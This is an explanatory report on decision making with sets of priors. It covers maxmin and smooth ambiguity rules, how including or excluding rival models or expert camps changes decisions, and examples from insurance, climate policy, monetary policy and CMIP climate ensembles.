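# Choosing which rival models and expert camps enter a set of priors

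## What a set of priors is and how decisions are made from it

In decision theory, a prior is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. A set of priors is a collection of such distributions that a decision maker considers together, without reducing them to one. Standard Bayesian theory requires a single distribution, but for many questions the available experts and scientific models supply several. Forecasts of climate change, hurricanes and heart disease all differ from model to model. Economists and statisticians have devised rules for making decisions from the whole set. Their recommendations can depend on which forecasts the set contains, but the rules don't specify which forecasts to include. Someone therefore has to decide which models and groups of experts to include, and on what grounds.

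### Why an average is not enough

In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) describe a couple, John and Lisa, who are considering extra insurance against heart disease. Both are 70 and smoke, and their test results match. In May 2010, five online calculators gave John a ten-year risk of 25% (the Mayo Clinic and the American Heart Association), 27% (the National Cholesterol Education Program), 50% (the University of Maryland Heart Center) and 53% (the Medical College of Wisconsin).

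The average is 36%, nine points away from the nearest of the five. John's calculators fall into two clusters, one near a quarter and one near a half, but the average doesn't show this. A man whose five calculators all returned 36% would have the same average. Under expected utility theory, which values an option by the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, both men should make the same choice. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, gives an extreme case in which one model assigns an event a probability of one and another assigns it zero. With equal weights they yield a probability of one half, and so does a large group of models that all assign probabilities very close to one half.

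Hurricane insurers face the same difficulty, according to *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg 2021). Risk Management Solutions, a leading modelling firm, averages 13 models into one forecast of how often hurricanes will reach the American coast. Some insurers distrust such averages enough to multiply the probabilities by a factor above one. Managers remote from the modelling choose this factor ad hoc. Better weights for the models are hard to find. Modellers usually base them on how well each model reproduces past hurricanes, but only about 300 storms are on record, a third of them major, and the many available scoring rules can favour almost any reasonable answer. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg accept averaging where uncertainty is small, data are ample and different scoring rules agree.

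Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probability distribution is right, rather than about outcomes under a known distribution. Daniel Ellsberg showed the difference with a thought experiment in 1961. Two urns hold 100 balls each, each either black or white. Urn I contains 50 of each colour, and the player does not know the mix in urn II. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but many would rather bet on urn I, whichever the colour. No single distribution fits these choices. Hill (2018) explains in *Decision under Uncertainty* that preferring urn I for a bet on black implies that black is more probable there than in urn II, and preferring it for a bet on white implies the same about white. Both cannot be true, because the probabilities of black and white in each urn must add up to one.

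A Bayesian can reply that the player knows nothing that favours either colour in urn II, so 50% is sensible there too. Gilboa and Marinacci attribute the appeal of this reply to the perfectly symmetric information about the colours in the urns. John has no such symmetry when he considers 25% and 53%.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, explain the preference for urn I as follows. The player has too little information about urn II to form one prior, considers several, and judges each bet by the lowest expected utility among them. In symbols, the value of an option a is

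V(a) = min over p in C of [ Σₛ p(s) · u(a(s)) ]

where C is the set of priors, p is one prior in it, s is a state of the world, p(s) is the probability of that state under p, a(s) is the outcome of the option in that state, and u is the utility of the outcome. The sum is the option's expected utility under a single prior. The decision maker finds the lowest such sum for each option and chooses the option whose lowest sum is highest.

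Suppose John keeps two of his calculators, which put his risk of illness at 25% and 50%. Without insurance, his utility is 100 if he stays healthy and 0 if he falls ill. With insurance, it is 60 in either case. Going uninsured has an expected utility of 0.75 × 100 = 75 under the first prior and 0.50 × 100 = 50 under the second, so its maxmin value is the lower figure, 50. Insurance has an expected utility of 60 under both priors, so John buys it. If he had first averaged the two forecasts to 37.5%, going uninsured would have had an expected utility of 62.5, and he would have declined the insurance.

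The same arithmetic reproduces the choices in Ellsberg's experiment. If C contains every probability of black in urn II from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour in that urn has a 30% chance of winning in the worst case, compared with 50% in urn I.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences, two of which distinguish it from Bayesian theory. Under certainty-independence, someone who prefers one option to another keeps that preference when both are mixed with the same sure outcome. In Bayesian theory, the preference must hold when both are mixed with any third option, even one that hedges the first option but not the second. Under uncertainty aversion, someone indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of them lower. Mixing can help because, for example, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or white from urn II gives an even chance of winning whatever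 the urn contains.

The second axiom is open to doubt. Hill notes that when the balls can have ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer the unknown urn. If that is reasonable, maxmin is too cautious as a general account of rational choice. The rule also ignores how credible each forecast is. If a calculator that John half distrusts gives the worst forecast for an option, that forecast alone determines how the option is rated.

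### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the decision maker give some priors more weight than others. For a finite set their formula is

V(a) = Σₚ μ(p) · φ( Σₛ p(s) · u(a(s)) )

The inner sum is again the expected utility of a under one prior. The new symbols are μ(p), the second-order weight on that prior, and φ, an increasing function applied to each expected utility before the weighted sum. The weights add up to one. In an early draft, Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and gets different probabilities. Here μ reflects the manager's view of how credible each expert is.

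The shape of φ expresses the manager's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to averaging the experts. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, a bad forecast lowers an option's value by more than an equally good one raises it, so options lose value when the experts disagree about their expected utility. A convenient concave choice is φ(x) = −e^(−λx), where a larger λ means stronger aversion to ambiguity. With equal weights on John's two calculators and λ = 0.1, going uninsured is worth −(0.5 × e^(−7.5) + 0.5 × e^(−5)), or about −0.00365, the same as a sure utility of 56.1. Insurance offers 60, so John insures at this value of λ, though he might not at another.

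| Rule | Sure utility equivalent to going uninsured | John's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two priors | 62.5 | Decline |
| Smooth, λ = 0.01 | 61.7 | Decline |
| Smooth, λ = 0.1 | 56.1 | Insure |
| Smooth, λ = 1 | 50.7 | Insure |
| Maxmin | 50 | Insure |

Maxmin is the limit of this series. Marinacci shows that as λ grows without bound, the value approaches the lowest expected utility among all priors with positive weight, so all that matters about a prior's weight is whether it is positive. At finite λ, the size of the weights matters a good deal. If John puts 80% of the weight on the calculator at 25% and keeps λ at 0.1, the value of going uninsured rises to 63.3 and he declines the policy. A decision maker can thus give a doubtful candidate a low weight instead of excluding it. Someone still has to choose which forecasts to list, and any forecast left out has a weight of zero.

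### Two readings of the set

Both formulas need a set of priors, C, which economists have interpreted in two ways. One interpretation, based on Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, treats C as a summary of how a person chooses, derived from their preferences. If those preferences satisfy the axioms and the person is not indifferent to everything, exactly one closed and convex set reproduces their choices under the maxmin rule. (A convex set includes every mixture of its members. For John, that adds all the probabilities between 25% and 50%, which doesn't change the minimum.)

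A set of priors inferred from someone's choices reflects both their beliefs and their attitude to uncertainty. According to a result that Hill surveys, if two people have the same utilities, the more uncertainty-averse person's set contains the other's. Someone who bets as if the share of black balls in urn II lay between 40% and 60% may have heard something about the urn or may tolerate ignorance well, and the maxmin model can't distinguish these explanations.

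On the other reading the set is information that reaches the decision maker from outside. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, point out that nothing in Gilboa and Schmeidler's construction supports treating C as the available information, because information does not appear in it. They add it. Their decision maker ranks options paired with a set P, knowing that the true distribution lies somewhere in P, and then applies maxmin to a selection from P. The selection may be all of P, a single distribution, or anything between. In one version the decision maker shrinks P towards its centre, which gives

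V(P, a) = ε × (lowest expected utility in P) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre of P)

where ε, between 0 and 1, measures aversion to imprecision. If P runs from 25% to 50%, going uninsured is worth 50ε + 62.5(1 − ε) to John, and he insures once ε exceeds 0.2. P records what the calculators reported, and ε records how much John minds that they disagree.

Marinacci also takes the set as given, and remarks that it may be based on expert advice and have several members because the experts advise differently. (His "models" are what this report calls priors, and his "prior" is the second-order weighting μ.) The formula alone does not determine which reading of the set is correct. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention both readings, C as an extension of personal belief and C as the possible distributions in a statistical problem of the kind Abraham Wald studied in 1950.

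The smooth model also leaves open whether the attitude towards ambiguity can be separated from the information available. Klibanoff and colleagues present the separation of ambiguity from the attitude towards it as a key feature of their model. Gajdos and colleagues object that the set there is still subjective, so the attitude is separated from the information only if the beliefs revealed by choice happen to match that information. Epstein raised a different challenge in 2010 with new examples in the style of Ellsberg's. The reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, finds that the model handles these examples and that the separation survives, but it does not answer the objection about information.

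Whether a forecast belongs in a set of priors is a separate question only when the set comes from outside the decision maker's choices. If John's set is a summary of his choices, those choices determine whether the Wisconsin calculator belongs in it. One may urge him to choose differently, but there is no earlier step at which he admits or rejects a forecast. If the set is information, someone assembled it before he chose, and may have done so well or badly.

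For public decisions, a set of priors must represent information, without anyone's tolerance for uncertainty built in. In Hill's example of climate policy, experts supply the factual judgements while society or its representatives supply the values. If the set already reflects somebody's tolerance for uncertainty, the experts who provide it have partly decided how cautious to be, which is a decision for society or its representatives. A ministry also can't easily infer a set from its own preferences, because it consults experts to find out what it should prefer.

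### Models, priors and camps

Models, priors and expert camps can all be proposed for inclusion in a set of priors. A model is an account of how a system works, precise enough to calculate with. A prior is a probability distribution over states, whether a model generates it or an expert states it. A camp is a group of experts who share a broad account of the problem and give similar probabilities.

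Counting models, priors and camps gives different totals. John's five calculators give only four distinct priors, because two of them agree on 25%. For Lisa, the same five give three. A simple average also depends on whether models or distinct priors are counted: John's is 36% across the five models and 38.75% across the four priors. Repetition does not affect maxmin, because a second copy of a prior cannot lower the minimum.

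The 13 hurricane models show how much the number of models can differ from the number of expert camps. According to Roussos and colleagues, the ensemble starts with two methods, one predicting landfalls from past landfalls and the other from storms that form in the Atlantic. Adding versions that include sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans makes four models. Each of the four has two variants, which brings the total to twelve, and the thirteenth is a long-run statistical model. The variants reflect rival explanations of the quiet 1970s and 1980s. "Shift" models treat those decades as one phase of an Atlantic cycle and assume that the phase may return. "Active Baseline" models attribute the quiet to cooling by aerosols, mostly volcanic, assume it will not return, and forecast more landfalls. The eight variants therefore represent two scientific positions on this question. An insurer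 could include all eight or just one for each position, and under the smooth model with equal weights on all members, the choice would affect the price of a policy.

### How large the set should be

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg describe a dilemma for any rule of this kind. If the set is large, many of the rules lead to excessive caution. In the case they study, insurers would stop selling much of the hurricane cover they now offer. If the set is small, the decision maker may leave out real uncertainty that bears on the choice.

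Both failures are easy to produce. If C contains every possible composition of Ellsberg's urn II, maxmin ranks a bet on black from that urn below the same bet on an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white. If John consults only the Mayo Clinic and the American Heart Association, going uninsured is worth 75 under every rule above, and he declines the policy without learning that two other medical centres put his risk about twice as high as those two do.

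The formulas don't determine where to stop between these extremes. Gajdos and colleagues state that they have no theory of how the information in P arises. Marinacci assumes that the set contains the true distribution, which no list of experts can guarantee. As a remedy, Roussos and colleagues propose the confidence approach, which uses wider sets for decisions with higher stakes, but someone must still judge which priors belong at each width.

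## How much the decision changes when one member is added or removed

John's choice about insurance depended on which calculators he consulted. With two options and a few camps, the recommendation can reverse more than once as camps are added to the set.

### The safeguard example

A government is considering a safeguard against a catastrophe that would cost 100. The safeguard costs 4 and cuts the loss from the catastrophe to 20. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the expected loss is 100p without the safeguard and 4 + 20p with it, so the safeguard has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 5%. Utility is the negative of loss, so maxmin means choosing the option whose highest expected loss across the camps is lowest.

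Camps A, B, C and D disagree about p but agree that the safeguard costs 4. Camp E agrees with B about the catastrophe but expects the safeguard to cost 25, perhaps because of side effects the others have overlooked.

| Camp | Probability of catastrophe | Cost of safeguard | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 4 | 0.1 | 4.02 |
| B | 1% | 4 | 1 | 4.2 |
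| C | 3% | 4 | 3 | 4.6 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| E | 1% | 25 | 1 | 25.2 |

Adding a camp can reverse the decision even if no camp changes its mind and nobody collects any data. If the government consults only A, B and C, the worst losses are 3 without the safeguard and 4.6 with it, so under maxmin the government rejects the safeguard. Adding D raises the worst losses to 20 without the safeguard and 8 with it, so the government adopts the safeguard, although three of the four camps still think it a waste of money. Adding E as well raises the worst loss with the safeguard to 25.2, while the worst loss without it stays at 20, so the government rejects the safeguard again.

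A government that gave every camp equal weight and took the plain average would make the same three decisions, so maxmin alone does not explain them.

| Members | Worst loss without / with | Average loss without / with | Decision under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 / 4.6 | 1.4 / 4.3 | Reject |
| A, B, C, D | 20 / 8 | 6.0 / 5.2 | Adopt |
| A, B, C, D, E | 20 / 25.2 | 5.0 / 9.2 | Reject |

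### What a new member can change under maxmin

Adding a member can lower an option's maxmin value but cannot raise it, because the minimum of a set never rises when the set grows. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) uses this inequality to prove a version of the result, surveyed by Hill, that links larger sets to greater ambiguity aversion.

A new member can therefore overturn a choice only by lowering the value of the option that is currently ahead, as D did to going without the safeguard and E did to the safeguard. Removing a member can overturn a choice only by raising the value of an option that is currently behind.

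The government can find the members that matter by checking which camp gives the worst figure for each option. With all five camps in the set, D gives the worst figure for going without the safeguard, and E gives the worst figure for adopting it. Removing A, B or C changes neither figure. Removing E changes the decision from rejecting the safeguard to adopting it. Removing D lowers the worst loss without the safeguard from 20 to 3, which strengthens the case for rejecting the safeguard.

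Adding a member inside the range the others already span changes nothing. If a new camp put the probability at 10%, its expected losses would be 10 and 6, and D's figures of 20 and 8 would remain the worst. In general, an option's expected utility under a mixture of priors is the same mixture of its expected utilities under each prior, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) applies this to financial shocks. It starts from a set in which each prior gives one shock a probability of 1, then adds every probability distribution over those shocks, which leaves the maxmin problem unchanged.

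A camp can change the decision even when its probability of catastrophe is within the range of the others. E reversed the decision with a probability of 1%, well inside the range from 0.1% to 20%. A prior has to cover everything that the options depend on, which here includes the cost of the safeguard. Every mixture of A, B, C and D puts that cost at 4 with certainty. E does not, so it lies outside all of those mixtures. Someone who listed the camps only by their probability of catastrophe would mistake E for a second copy of B and leave it out.

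A member that doesn't affect one decision may change another. The proof in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences* also shows that for any prior outside a closed and convex set, some option does worse under that prior than under every member of the set. Camp A doesn't affect the decision about the safeguard, but it does affect the value of a contract that pays the government 100 if the catastrophe happens. The contract's maxmin value is 0.1 with A in the set and 1 without it. A government that uses one set for many decisions therefore can't discard A just because it didn't affect the first one.

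Larger sets lead to more cautious choices, as *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) also notes, but caution in this sense does not always mean spending on protection. With E in the set, the government's cautious choice is to go without the safeguard.

### Removing a member from sets of real models

In *Climate Policies Under Climate Model Uncertainty*, Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017) attached the climate modules of DICE, FUND and PAGE, three well-known models of the climate and the economy used by economists and policymakers, in turn to one common model of economic growth. They added a fourth module in which burning fossil fuel causes no warming. They regard this as contrary to all the scientific evidence, but included it because people with power over policy held that view. They worked out the best carbon price and renewable energy subsidy for each module, then calculated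 how each of these policies would perform if a different module were correct.

Their welfare figures make it possible to drop one module at a time and see which policy maxmin selects.

| Policy designed for | Initial carbon price, $ per tonne of carbon | Lowest welfare, all four modules | Lowest welfare, no-warming module removed | Lowest welfare, DICE module removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 76 | **729.134** | **729.134** | 729.345 |
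| PAGE | 47 | 729.080 | 729.080 | **729.387** |
| FUND | 51 | 729.095 | 729.095 | 729.385 |
| No warming | 0 | 728.518 | 728.518 | 729.186 |

The no-warming module makes no difference, because every policy does better under it than under the other three. Without the DICE module, however, maxmin switches to the PAGE policy, and the initial carbon price falls from $76 to $47. The gap widens later: the price peaks at $432 under the DICE policy and at $125 under the PAGE policy. (PAGE beats FUND by a hair, but their prices are similar.)

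DICE is the worst case and so determines the maxmin policy, but this may be the result of a simplification. Rezai and van der Ploeg left greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide out of their versions of the modules, and they think including them would probably bring the PAGE and FUND policies into line with the DICE policy.

A member that does not affect the decision under maxmin can still change it under a different rule. Minimax regret measures how far each policy falls short of the best available policy under each module, and selects the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding the no-warming module changes the selected policy from FUND to PAGE. It also raises the DICE policy's largest shortfall from 0.042 to 0.273, because a high carbon price is costly if carbon does no harm.

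One model can also dominate a central bank's choice of policy. In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) looked for an interest-rate rule that would limit the worst loss across four models in use at the European Central Bank. They then asked what weights on the models would lead someone who minimises average loss to choose the same rule. The model in which the economy is hardest to stabilise must receive between 96% and 100% of the weight, depending on how much the bank cares about output. Any remainder goes to one other model. The other two get no weight, so the bank could remove either of them without changing its policy.

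This supports Sims's complaint in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* that minimax methods are convenient approximations to Bayesian decision-making rather than improvements on it. Kuester and Wieland expect most policymakers to find the implied weights too lopsided, and propose minimising a mixture of the average loss and the worst loss. Equal weights don't remove the dominant model's influence either, because its losses are so much larger than the others' that it also has the most effect on the average. The rule for equal weights therefore looks much like the best rule for that model alone.

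### When the members carry weights

With the smooth ambiguity model, the government can include D but give it less weight than the other camps. Suppose D gets 5% of the second-order weight and A, B and C get about 31.7% each. Let φ(x) = −exp(−θx), where x is expected utility, or minus the expected loss, and θ measures aversion to ambiguity, as λ did in John's case.

Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, give a formula for how much each model counts once aversion to ambiguity has done its work. The adjusted weight of model m is

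p̂ₘ = pₘ · φ′(EUₘ) / Σₙ pₙ · φ′(EUₙ)

where pₘ is the original weight, EUₘ is the expected utility of the option under that model, and φ′ is the slope of φ. The sum in the denominator runs over all the models and makes the adjusted weights add up to one. Because φ is concave, its slope is steepest where expected utility is low, so pessimistic models gain weight. With the exponential φ, the calculation comes down to multiplying each camp's weight by exp(θ × expected loss) and rescaling.

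The multipliers for going without the safeguard at θ = 0.1 are 1.01 for A, 1.11 for B, 1.35 for C and 7.39 for D. Multiplying D's 5% by 7.39 gives 0.37. The other three together come to 1.10, so D's share of the total is 25%. At θ = 0.2, D's multiplier is 54.6 and its share is 68%.

| θ | D's adjusted weight without the safeguard | Sure loss equivalent to no safeguard | Sure loss equivalent to safeguard | Choice |
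|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 5% | 2.30 | 4.46 | Reject |
| 0.1 | 25% | 3.83 | 4.50 | Reject |
| 0.2 | 68% | 6.95 | 4.55 | Adopt |

The choice flips at a θ of about 0.126. D has only a twentieth of the weight, but if the government had left it out at θ = 0.2, the equivalent losses would have been 1.5 and 4.3, and the government would have rejected the safeguard.

The adjusted weights are easy to misuse. Millner and colleagues derive them for a continuous choice, how much to cut greenhouse gas emissions. At the best amount, a small further cut has no effect on expected utility when averaged across the models with these weights. The safeguard is a yes-or-no choice, and each option has its own adjusted weights, so the decision has to come from comparing the two options' totals. With the safeguard in place, D's weight is only 7% at θ = 0.1 and 10% at θ = 0.2. Someone who averaged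 the camps' probabilities using the θ = 0.1 weights for going without the safeguard would get about 6%, and would wrongly conclude that the government should adopt the safeguard.

With plain averaging, the safeguard is worth having only if D's weight is at least 19.5%. That threshold falls to 6.8% at θ = 0.1, 2% at θ = 0.2 and about 0.03% at θ = 0.5. Giving D a low weight is therefore a real alternative to excluding it only when aversion to ambiguity is moderate. At θ = 0.5, the government would have to distinguish a weight of 0.03% from zero, and it is hard to see what evidence about a camp of experts could support that distinction.

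Aversion to ambiguity does not always favour protection either. Millner and colleagues show that it leads to larger emissions cuts if cuts help most under the models with the lowest expected utility, and to smaller cuts if they help least under those models. In both cases the decision maker moves towards policies that bring the models' expected utilities closer together. Among A to D, the safeguard narrows the range of expected losses from 0.1–20 to 4.02–8. Adding E widens the range with the safeguard to 4.02–25.2. If the government gives D and E 5% each and the other three camps 30% each, the equivalent losses at θ = 0.2 are 6.9 without the safeguard and 11.6 with it. The government therefore rejects the safeguard, for which E's adjusted weight is 77%.

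Optimistic members have much less effect. Van der Ploeg and Rezai (2017), in *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers*, start from the standard DICE model, for which the best carbon price in 2020 is $21.1 per tonne of carbon dioxide. They then add a model in which emissions cause no warming. If the policymaker averages the two models, giving the added one a weight of 10% lowers the price to $19.1, and a weight of 50% lowers it to $10.8. A policymaker strongly averse to ambiguity treats the 50% as if it were 20% and sets the price at $17.1. In the maxmin limit, the added model has no effect.

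### How a nearly discredited model blocked zero inflation

*The conquest of US inflation* (Cogley and Sargent, 2005) describes a case in which plain averaging did not solve this problem, even though it lets a government give an implausible camp a weight close to zero.

American inflation rose slowly through the 1960s, was high and volatile over the next ten years, and fell sharply soon after 1980. By the early 1970s there was already good statistical evidence for the natural rate hypothesis, which holds that a central bank cannot permanently lower unemployment by raising inflation. To find out why the Federal Reserve took another decade to act on it, Cogley and Sargent simulate a central bank that considers three models of the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. Higher inflation can lower unemployment permanently in the Samuelson–Solow model, but only temporarily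 in the Solow–Tobin model. In the Lucas–Sargent model, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so deliberate inflation does not reduce it and the best inflation rate is always zero.

Every quarter the simulated bank re-estimates the three models with the latest data and updates the probability of each by Bayes' theorem. It then chooses the policy that minimises

expected loss = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + α₃L₃

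where αᵢ is the current probability of model i, and Lᵢ is the loss that the bank expects under that model, a discounted sum of squared unemployment and squared inflation over all future quarters. There is no φ here and no minimum over models. The bank is an ordinary Bayesian that averages.

Cogley and Sargent start the bank in 1960 with a probability of 98% on Samuelson–Solow and 1% on each of the other two models, because economists had not yet invented those two. They give it the actual inflation and unemployment figures up to 2002. Samuelson–Solow keeps almost all the probability through the 1960s. In the early 1970s inflation and unemployment rise together, contrary to that model, and within five years its probability falls almost to zero. The probability of Lucas–Sargent rises from almost zero in the late 1960s to about one half by 1973 and almost one by 1975. It remains the most probable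 model until the early 1980s, and afterwards shares the lead with Solow–Tobin.

From 1975 the bank is nearly certain of a model under which zero inflation is best. Yet the inflation rate it chooses in those years is far from zero, and often above actual US inflation.

The explanation is that the other two models, as estimated in the 1970s, predicted that zero inflation would push unemployment to the levels of the Great Depression. For long stretches, they also predicted that unemployment would keep moving away from its target without limit. If a deviation grows by a factor g each quarter, its square grows by g², while discounting shrinks it by a factor β. The sum over all future quarters is finite only if βg² is below one. At the bank's discount rate of 4% a year, any growth above about 0.5% a quarter makes the expected loss infinite. The expected loss from zero inflation was infinite under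 Solow–Tobin until 1976, and under Samuelson–Solow for most of the period from 1975 to 1985.

An infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. The bank therefore avoided zero inflation whenever Samuelson–Solow implied an infinite loss from it, however small that model's probability, α₁, became. In effect the Bayesian average behaved like maxmin. The bank followed the best policy for Solow–Tobin while that model was the worst case, then switched to the best policy for Samuelson–Solow. On one date in the 1970s neither model implied an infinite loss, and the chosen inflation rate dropped close to zero.

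When Cogley and Sargent raise the starting probability of Solow–Tobin from 1% to 20%, 40% and 60%, the bank's policy during the high inflation of the 1970s stays virtually the same, because these probabilities do not determine which model is the worst case. Heavier discounting, up to 20% a year, also makes little difference. The bank would need a discount rate of about 45% a quarter to remove the infinite losses.

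Inflation comes down in the simulation when new data change the estimates of the two pessimistic models, which lets the bank act on the model it has believed for most of a decade. By 1985 neither pessimistic model implies that zero inflation would cause an infinite loss, and by the 1990s both predict that it would raise unemployment by only a few percentage points.

How much of this carries over to other decisions depends on whether infinite losses are realistic. Unemployment can't exceed 100%, so the infinity arises because the linear equations are extended for ever and the bank evaluates each policy as if it were permanent, although it will revise the policy next quarter. With finite losses, the weights matter again. Van der Ploeg and Rezai make the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet at any positive probability. In their climate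 problem the losses are large but finite, and a policymaker who averages and can only choose whether to price carbon should do so unless the chance that emissions are harmless exceeds about 70%. D's expected loss of 20 is also finite, so the average can go against D when D has a weight of 5%. Still, infinite sums were only part of the reason for the fears in the simulation. In 1978 the economist Arthur Okun put the cost of reducing inflation through recession at about $200 billion of output per percentage point, roughly a tenth of GDP.

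The result also depends on which version of each model the bank holds. Cogley and Sargent estimate the two pessimistic models by explaining inflation with unemployment. Estimated this way on data up to 1979, the models predict that lowering inflation by one point for two years would lose about 64% of a year's output under Samuelson–Solow and 23% under Solow–Tobin. When unemployment is instead explained with inflation, the predicted loss is close to zero under both, and the models fit the data about as well. The direction of the regression therefore affects the predicted loss more than the choice between the two theories does, but a list of candidates that named only the theories would omit it.

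The study shows that a careful central bank with these models could have tolerated high inflation, but it doesn't show that the Federal Reserve reasoned this way. Cogley and Sargent think the rival explanations also have some truth, including the one that officials were slow to notice a rise in the natural rate of unemployment.

### When no option is safe under every member

With three models, the simulated bank could always find a policy, even if a strange one, that kept the expected loss finite under all of them. For a short time in the mid-1970s, both pessimistic models implied an infinite loss under zero inflation. The bank's chosen inflation rate rose sharply because only an extreme policy could stabilise both models.

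Cogley and Sargent warn that a bank free to keep adding models could become paralysed. With enough unusual models on the list, every policy may have an infinite loss under at least one of them. Every policy's expected loss is then infinite, so the average can't rank them. Maxmin would also fail to rank the options in the safeguard example if one camp expected an unlimited loss without the safeguard and another expected an unlimited loss with it. Both options would have a value of minus infinity, whatever the remaining camps believed and however many there were.

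One remedy they mention is Occam's window, which excludes models whose probability falls below a threshold. They explain that they did not need it because they used only three conventional models. But even three can be too many, because when they replaced their main data series with consumer prices and the unemployment rate of white men aged 20 and over, the same three models produced a system that no policy could stabilise.

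## Drawing up the list of candidates

Cogley and Sargent's simulated bank chose among three models that economists already knew. Most lists of candidates also start from existing models or published estimates, so the gaps in a list depend on who had the means and motive to add to it. The best-documented case comes from climate science.

### What a climate model needs to get in

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) began in the 1990s as a comparison of a handful of climate models. It has since contributed to every report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Any modelling group can take part if it runs a standard set of experiments. Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016) set out the requirements for the sixth phase, CMIP6, in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*.

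| Experiment | What the group simulates | Minimum length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere only | 1979 to 2014, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice | 36 |
| Control | A constant climate under the conditions of 1850 | 500 |
| Abrupt change | Carbon dioxide jumps to four times its 1850 level and stays there | 150 |
| Gradual change | Carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year | 150 |
| Historical | 1850 to 2014 | 165 |

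The experiments total about 1,000 simulated years. Groups must also describe the model on a common template and deliver the output in a common format. These requirements are procedural, so a model that warmed twice as fast as the real world between 1850 and 2014 would still qualify if its group ran the experiments and submitted the files correctly.

CMIP7, the current phase, works in the same way. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) lists eight mandatory experiments. The three new ones measure how carbon dioxide and other human influences disturb the planet's energy balance. CMIP's participation guide calls these experiments "required" in one place and "encouraged" in another. But a group can't register a model until a reviewer has accepted its documentation, and can't publish files that fail a format check,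 which includes a minimum size for the blocks of data inside each file.

CMIP models are evaluated for accuracy only after they enter. According to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), CMIP7 has software that runs standard evaluations as soon as a group publishes its data, so developers quickly learn about their model's biases. A procedural entry test can also admit new kinds of model. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI-based weather and climate models, notes that these models could run the full set of experiments that CMIP requires.

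The planners of CMIP7 considered being more selective about models. CMIP3, whose results appeared in the 2007 assessment, had 23 models from 16 institutions, whereas CMIP6 officially had more than 100, and computing time is limited. Dunne and colleagues explain why they decided against choosing models in advance. Nobody knows how a new model will respond to carbon dioxide until its group has run it, and its ancestry is a poor guide. The atmospheric part of the Norwegian model NorESM2 is very close to that of the American model CESM2, yet the climate sensitivity (the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) is 5.2°C in CESM2 and 2.5°C in one version of NorESM2. Rankings also depend on which variables the judges score, and the more variables they include, the less the models differ overall.

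These are good reasons to include a wide range of models, but they don't imply that all the models included are equally credible. Dunne and colleagues themselves favour selecting and weighting models after the runs are complete.

Users often shorten the list again for practical reasons. *ClimateSet* (Kaltenborn, Lange and colleagues, 2023), which builds a dataset for machine learning, started from the 58 CMIP6 models with projections of future scenarios. It kept the 36 that had monthly data, a fine enough grid and results for all four required scenarios, so a model could drop out because its group had skipped one scenario.

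### Why the spread is not the uncertainty

Tebaldi and Knutti (2007) discuss collections of models like CMIP in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*. These collections are usually called ensembles of opportunity, because the organisers ask for results from anyone willing to contribute. Whether a model appears depends on its group's interest, funding and computing resources. The sampling is therefore neither systematic nor random, and the ensemble could change even if scientific knowledge did not.

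When a probability comes from counting models, near-duplicates on the list can change it. Tebaldi and Knutti describe a 2001 method that used the share of 17 models in which an event occurred as the event's probability. If the event occurs in eight of the 17, its probability is 47%. If the group behind one of those eight models then submits two more versions with the same result, the probability rises to 10 out of 19, or 53%, although nobody has learned anything about the climate.

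The range of results across the models is also likely to be too narrow. Modellers adjust each model to match observations as closely as they can. Tebaldi and Knutti write that once modellers are satisfied, they rarely check whether other settings would fit equally well and give a different forecast. In a lecture, Knutti (2007) called the result a "collection of best guesses", more likely to understate the uncertainty than to overstate it. Models that share code narrow the range further.

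For example, the climate sensitivity of the models in these ensembles ranged from about 2.0°C to 4.5°C in 2007. Most studies that used other methods, such as simpler models combined with records of past warming, found a substantial probability of values above 4.5°C, perhaps up to 6°C or more. No model in the ensembles came close to such values, but CMIP6 later included CESM2 at 5.2°C. Dunne and colleagues report that observed trends in sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean also lie at the edge of the range the CMIP6 models simulate, or outside it.

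Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, treat the range of an ensemble as a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty and expect further experiments to widen it. But this bound is reliable only if the ensemble members at the ends of the range are realistic, and some CMIP6 models warm too much to match the historical record.

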